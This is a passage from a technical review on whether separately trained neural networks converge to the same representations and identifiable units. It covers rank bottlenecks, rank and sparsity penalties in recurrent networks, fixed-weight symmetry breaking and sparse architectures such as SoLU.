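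Jacot reports earlier proofs that, as n grows, the cost per layer approaches a limit between the largest rank of the function's derivative and the bottleneck rank. When these two ranks are equal, the limit equals both. For the circle, the proofs show only that the limit is between 1 and 2. Jacot conjectures that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank.

Jacot then proves that the weights have a bottleneck. If the squared weights of an n-layer network sum to at most nk + c, and the function's derivative has rank k at some input, the weight matrices are close to matrices with k singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. For a fixed function and c, the squared differences summed over all layers stay below a bound that does not grow with n. If that bound is 10 and the network has 1,000 layers, at least 900 of the weight matrices have a squared difference of at most 0.1.

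Proving that the activations are also nearly k-dimensional requires a further condition, which limits how sensitive the outputs are to changes in the weights. Training with a sufficiently large learning rate can enforce this condition. Without it, the activations can grow without limit as layers are added, and Jacot constructs a function for which they do.

Even the dimension may differ from the one the task needs. In an experiment with a true rank of 2, deeper networks settled on lower ranks, and beyond 25 layers training failed and left all the weights at zero. Each rank can have its own local minimum, so runs with the same architecture could in principle end up with different dimensions. Jacot often found networks with too many dimensions, but never one that fitted the data with too few, although such solutions exist.

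The theory implies much less about axes. The cost does not depend on how the inner representation is rotated, so Jacot compares representations only through their inner products. Where the representation converges to a limit that changes smoothly from layer to layer, the activations reaching the bottleneck's ReLUs are nonnegative, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged and can't select axes as they do when units switch on and off.

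Jacot trained a 25-layer network, 200 units wide, to predict how the loss of a small optimisation problem would fall over time from a high-dimensional starting point. The answer depends only on the starting point's position along a certain axis and its distance from that axis. The network's inner layers became two-dimensional and mapped starting points with the same position and distance to the same place. But the two inner coordinates matched position and distance only up to an invertible map, which is the same freedom that a flexible decoder leaves in an autoencoder's code.

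## Constraints added during training to make runs agree

Weight decay, which many developers already use, can narrow a network's representation but leaves its axes undetermined. Some researchers have added constraints that ordinary networks lack and checked whether these made separate training runs more alike. The closest side-by-side test of rank and sparsity used recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry a hidden state from each step to the next.

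### Rank and sparsity penalties in recurrent networks

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 recurrent networks, 50 for each setting. At step t, a standard network computes

h_t = tanh(W_h h_{t−1} + W_x x_t + b),

usually with 128 units, and a linear readout turns the hidden state h_t into the output. There were four tasks: remembering the last nonzero input on each of several channels, generating a sine wave of a given frequency, reporting which of two pulses was larger after a delay, and tracking a position from speed and direction. Training stopped at about the same error in every run of a task, so unequal performance can't explain the differences between runs.

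Huang and colleagues compared behaviour by doubling the length of the trials or delays and measuring how much the error varied between runs. To compare the dynamics of two runs, they fitted each network with a matrix A that predicts its next state from its recent states, then computed min ‖A₁ − QA₂Qᵀ‖ over all rotations and reflections Q. To compare weights, they computed min ‖W₁ − PᵀW₂P‖ over all permutations P, where W₁ and W₂ are the recurrent matrices of the two runs.

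The low-rank penalty added the sum of the singular values of W_h to the loss, and the sparsity penalty added the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The sparsity penalty makes the weights sparse, which is different from making the code sparse. Both penalties made runs more alike on all three measures and all four tasks.

| Change to the network or task | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
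|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank penalty | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Sparsity penalty | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Wider network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |

Feature learning here means how far training moves a network from its random starting features.

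The results for weights are hard to interpret. Both penalties shrink the weights, and halving the weights of two networks halves the distance between them even if they agree no better. Comparing widths has a similar problem, because Huang and colleagues divided the distance by the number of parameters, which is n² for n units. For unrelated matrices with entries of a fixed typical size, the distance grows in proportion to n, so the score halves whenever the width doubles.

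The weight distance is also invariant to permutations of the units but not to the sign changes that tanh networks allow. If the weights are spread evenly, flipping the signs of 64 of the 128 units gives a recurrent matrix about as far from the original as an unrelated matrix of the same size.

The dynamics results are better evidence. Multiplying a network's activity by a constant does not change A, and separate runs differed about ten times as much as two samples of activity from one network. However, the measure ignores rotations, so it can't show whether individual units match. This may be why the dynamics became more alike as networks got wider, while Brown and colleagues found no such trend when they matched individual neurons in image classifiers.

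In theory, a sparsity penalty on the weights can favour particular axes, but a rank penalty can't. For example, rotating the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) by 45 degrees gives a matrix whose four entries are all 0.5. The rotation raises the sum of the absolute values from 1 to 2 but leaves the sum of the singular values at 1. Matching units one-to-one across runs, with and without each penalty, would test this.

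Huang and colleagues also compared representations with singular vector canonical correlation analysis, which finds the most strongly correlated directions in the main subspaces of two networks. None of the changes in the table had the same consistent effect on this measure. They attribute this to recurrent networks computing through changes over time, which a comparison of separate states misses. This explanation is reasonable, but it means more similar dynamics do not imply more similar representations.

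Ordinary runs may also agree because training tends to find only some of the solutions the task allows. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that the type of solution a two-neuron network learned depended on its initial connections. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks one after another and, to make them differ, penalised linear predictability between each new network's activity and that of earlier ones. The new networks still solved the tasks, but they kept information in subspaces that changed over time instead of in a stable state. Some did better on difficult tests outside the training conditions.

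### Connections that activity does not reveal

A rank penalty strengthens training's existing tendency to make low-rank changes to recurrent weights. In *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020) found that low-rank matrices describe the changes gradient descent makes to these weights, even when nothing restricts their rank.

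Other objectives favour high rank. In the main example of *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026), a linear network receives a number as a brief pulse and must output it after a delay τ. Its state x follows dx/dt = −x + Wx + bu(t), where u is the input, and its output is cᵀx. Qian and Pehlevan minimise the total squared activity plus λ times the squared weights.

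When λ is large, the best recurrent matrix is W = αccᵀ, which has rank one and holds the number only along the readout direction c. For delays of at least 1, α approaches 1 and the activity hardly fades. Because c determines this solution, two runs with different readouts would be rotated copies of each other.

When λ is small, the network reduces its activity by keeping the signal weak for most of the delay. The signal passes through a chain of directions, growing at each link, and reaches the readout direction at time τ. With N units, the activity penalty can't fall below τ/N, and a long chain comes within a constant factor of this limit. A different design, which uses oscillations, also does, so low activity alone does not determine the mechanism.

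The chain has high rank, but its activity has only a few effective dimensions. If activity grows tenfold at each link, the last link accounts for about 99 per cent of the variance. CKA weights directions by their variance, so it would mostly compare the last links of two such networks. Yet during the delay, small changes in activity along low-variance directions can affect the output more than changes along the dominant one. When Qian and Pehlevan also penalised sensitivity to noise, the effective dimension of the activity rose as λ fell, so this dimension can sometimes reflect the rank.

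Recording every unit may still leave the weights undetermined. *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs* (Ger and Barak, 2026) covers networks with a rank-one recurrent matrix uvᵀ, an input vector m and a readout vector z. If the network is linear and starts from rest, its activity always has the form κ_m m + κ_u u. The output depends on the weights only through vᵀm, vᵀu, zᵀm and zᵀu.

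Adding to v any vector perpendicular to both m and u therefore changes the recurrent matrix without changing any unit's activity. In the linear layers considered earlier, two runs with the same function had the same matrix W, but here the activity covers too few directions to determine W.

Ger and Barak identify six quantities that do not affect the output: the squared lengths of the four vectors and the dot products mᵀu and zᵀv. They built two networks that differed in some of these quantities but gave the same outputs, even with noisy inputs. When they trained both networks further, one network's loss stalled for a while and the other's did not. These quantities affect learning because gradient descent changes zᵀm, for example, at a rate that depends on ‖m‖² + ‖z‖².

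They also describe the two networks' hidden activity as identical. That is true of the coordinates κ_m and κ_u, but the lengths of m and u and the angle between them affect the inner products between states, so CKA could detect a difference in these lengths or this angle. Only ‖v‖², ‖z‖² and zᵀv cannot be detected in a full recording.

An elementwise nonlinearity again removes some of the freedom. With a smooth activation function similar to tanh, the output also depends on the lengths of m and u and their inner product, which leaves three hidden quantities instead of six. This derivation assumes very many units and Gaussian weights. Ger and Barak also simulated ten pairs of identical networks. They trained the two networks in each pair on different tasks, then trained both on the same third task. With a little noise added to the measurements, a classifier could still identify the earlier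 task from the hidden quantities, but not from the quantities that determine the output.

### Fixed weights that distinguish neurons

None of these penalties determines the order of the units. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, study architectures that are meant to determine it, so that neuron 17 has the same feature in every run and nobody has to match units after training. A layer in these architectures uses the weights

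F + D ⊙ W,

where ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. F and D are part of the architecture and identical in every run, and only W changes during training. If an entry of D is 0, the corresponding weight stays at its value in F. One existing scheme, the W-asymmetric network, fixes a different set of weights for each neuron at random values. Another, called syre, adds a fixed random number to every weight and scales the trainable parts slightly unevenly. On paper, giving each neuron its own pattern of fixed weights removes every permutation symmetry.

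But the neurons may still be interchangeable on the inputs they actually receive. If all inputs lie in a k-dimensional subspace, only the part of a neuron's weight vector within that subspace affects its output. A neuron with no connection to one pixel may recover that pixel's value from correlated pixels. Two neurons with different connections can then compute exactly the same functions.

Some neurons may need larger weights than others to compute the same function. Bürgin and colleagues define the realisation cost of a function for a neuron as the smallest norm of trainable weights with which the neuron can compute it. Weight decay favours small norms, so training with it should tend to give each feature to a neuron with a low realisation cost for that feature.

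Their example has two neurons and four inputs that depend on only two numbers, s and t:

x = (s, εs, t, εt), with ε between 0 and 1.

Neuron 1 is connected to the first and fourth inputs, and neuron 2 to the second and third. The weights of the missing connections are fixed at zero, and all other weights are free. To read s, neuron 1 needs a weight of 1 on the first input, while neuron 2 needs a weight of 1/ε on the second. To read t, neuron 1 needs a weight of 1/ε and neuron 2 needs a weight of 1. If the layer has to read s with one neuron and t with the other, the sums of squared weights are as follows.

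| ε | Neuron 1 reads s, neuron 2 reads t | Neuron 1 reads t, neuron 2 reads s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 200 |
| 0 | 2 | impossible |

The connections are the same in every row, and the inputs always have rank 2. At ε = 0.1, weight decay strongly favours one arrangement. At ε = 1, both arrangements have the same penalty, so separate runs can reach different arrangements even though the architecture has no permutation symmetry.

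The rows differ in the coherence of the input subspace, which measures how closely the subspace lines up with any single input coordinate. Coherence ranges from k/d to 1 for d inputs, and here it equals 1/(1 + ε²). Bürgin and colleagues prove that when coherence is low, randomly chosen connections give all neurons nearly the same costs. They expect real data and hidden layers to have low coherence, so removing connections at random should usually do little to distinguish neurons.

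### Why a low-rank input makes neurons easier to swap

Large fixed weights distinguish neurons better. The part of neuron i's fixed weights that lies in the input subspace is a point vᵢ with k coordinates, and the squared weight norm the neuron needs to compute a function grows with the function's distance from that point. When the fixed weights are much larger than the trained ones, swapping the functions of neurons i and j adds about 2‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²/μ to the squared norm of the weights, where μ is the average squared entry of D. This increase is small when vᵢ and vⱼ are close together.

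A low-dimensional subspace has little room to keep the points apart. For m neurons with random fixed weights and a k-dimensional subspace, Bürgin and colleagues prove that the smallest gap is at least proportional to √k · m^(−2/k). Ignoring constants, the bound for 64 neurons is 0.02 for k = 2, 1.0 for k = 8 and 4.4 for k = 32.

A low-rank bottleneck can therefore make the units that take input from it less identifiable. If a linear bottleneck of width 2 feeds a layer of 64 such neurons, all 64 points lie in one plane, however many coordinates the layer receives, so some of them will almost certainly be close together. This makes it harder to identify which neuron carries which feature, but two runs may still have the same features in a different order.

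The theory assumes that the inputs lie exactly in the subspace, but it holds approximately when they lie near the subspace. If two neurons agree on the main k dimensions of the data, their mean squared difference on the full data is at most a constant times the variance outside those dimensions.

### Fixed weights in trained networks

To test the theory, Bürgin and colleagues trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits and ResNets on CIFAR-10. Without large fixed weights, W-asymmetric networks behaved much like ordinary ones. The straight path between two runs had a high barrier, and reordering the neurons lowered it. With large fixed weights, the barrier was low without reordering in the fully connected networks, and to some degree in the ResNets. Reordering still lowered the barrier for syre ResNets, which suggests that some of their neurons had swapped roles despite the fixed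 weights.

A flat path does not prove that neurons match, but Bürgin and colleagues also correlated the neurons' activations directly. As they increased the fixed weights, pairing neurons by index became nearly as good as the best possible matching, while random pairings remained much worse.

They tested the effect of dimension on artificial data, using layers of 64 neurons. With large fixed weights, the training accuracy halfway between two runs was 46.4 percentage points below that of the runs for k = 2, 15.7 points below for k = 8 and 6.1 points below for k = 32. These figures come from only two pairs of networks for each k, but their order matches the theory's prediction. Without fixed weights, many swaps would have left the norm unchanged and some would have reduced it, so training had not found the arrangement with the lowest norm.

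Another experiment varied coherence without fixed weights. The data consisted of two random numbers, each copied to between 1 and 10 of 20 input positions, and each neuron kept each input connection with a probability of 15 per cent. The share of neurons that receive both numbers rises from about 2 per cent with one copy of each to about 65 per cent with ten, when most neurons can replace each other. As predicted, the barrier between runs was low with few copies and high with many.

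Large fixed weights limit what a network can learn. Bürgin and colleagues prove that if the trained part of a two-layer ReLU network stays small, the network remains close to one with random features and can't approximate some functions well. They conclude that strong symmetry breaking reduces feature learning.

The same limit affects how to interpret correlations between runs. Suppose the trained part of each neuron's preactivation is at most β times as large as the fixed part. A step in one of their proofs then implies that, for inputs with mean zero, the preactivations of same-index neurons in two runs have a correlation of at least 1 − 2β². For β = 0.3 this is 0.82, whatever the runs have learned. As with frozen early blocks, some of the agreement comes from weights the runs share. Removing the fixed part before correlating the neurons would show how much of the agreement training produced.

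### Sparsity built into the architecture

Instead of adding an identifiable SAE to a trained model, developers can build sparsity into the model itself, usually to make its units easier to interpret. Softmax linear units (SoLU) do this with an activation function that multiplies each coordinate by its softmax weight:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

SoLU leaves a feature that lies along one axis almost unchanged. For example, it maps (4, 0, 0) to (3.86, 0, 0). If the same feature is rotated by 45 degrees to (2.83, 2.83, 0), SoLU reduces it to (1.37, 1.37, 0). SoLU thus favours features that lie along axes, although a LayerNorm after it can restore the overall scale.

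In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) added SoLU and a LayerNorm just before each skip connection in small image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by nearly 50 per cent in networks whose blocks expand the number of channels before filtering the image, as MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3 do. It hardly changed in networks modelled on ConvNeXt, which filter first. In the MobileNetV3 version, SoLU also made the features of different channels overlap more, although it is meant to reduce this overlap. Both results concern single networks, so they do not show whether separate runs learn the same features.

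The main evidence for two other designs also comes from interpreting individual models. The first, codebook features, replaces an activation vector with the sum of a few vectors from a learned list, and researchers check whether each entry has a recognisable meaning. Entries are either present or absent and do not vary in strength, so the uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries do not apply directly. Rotating the whole list along with the surrounding weights also leaves what the network computes unchanged, as long as it chooses entries by their inner products with the activations.

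In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse transformers, in which nearly all weights are zero, and found that small sets of connections carry out particular tasks. Sparse weights could make runs agree more closely than the other designs do, because a limit on the number of nonzero weights favours particular axes, even in the residual stream, as the sparsity penalty on recurrent weights does. Runs could still put different features on those axes. One could test this by training the same sparse transformer from several seeds and matching the coordinates of the residual stream one to one across runs, with and without a random rotation.
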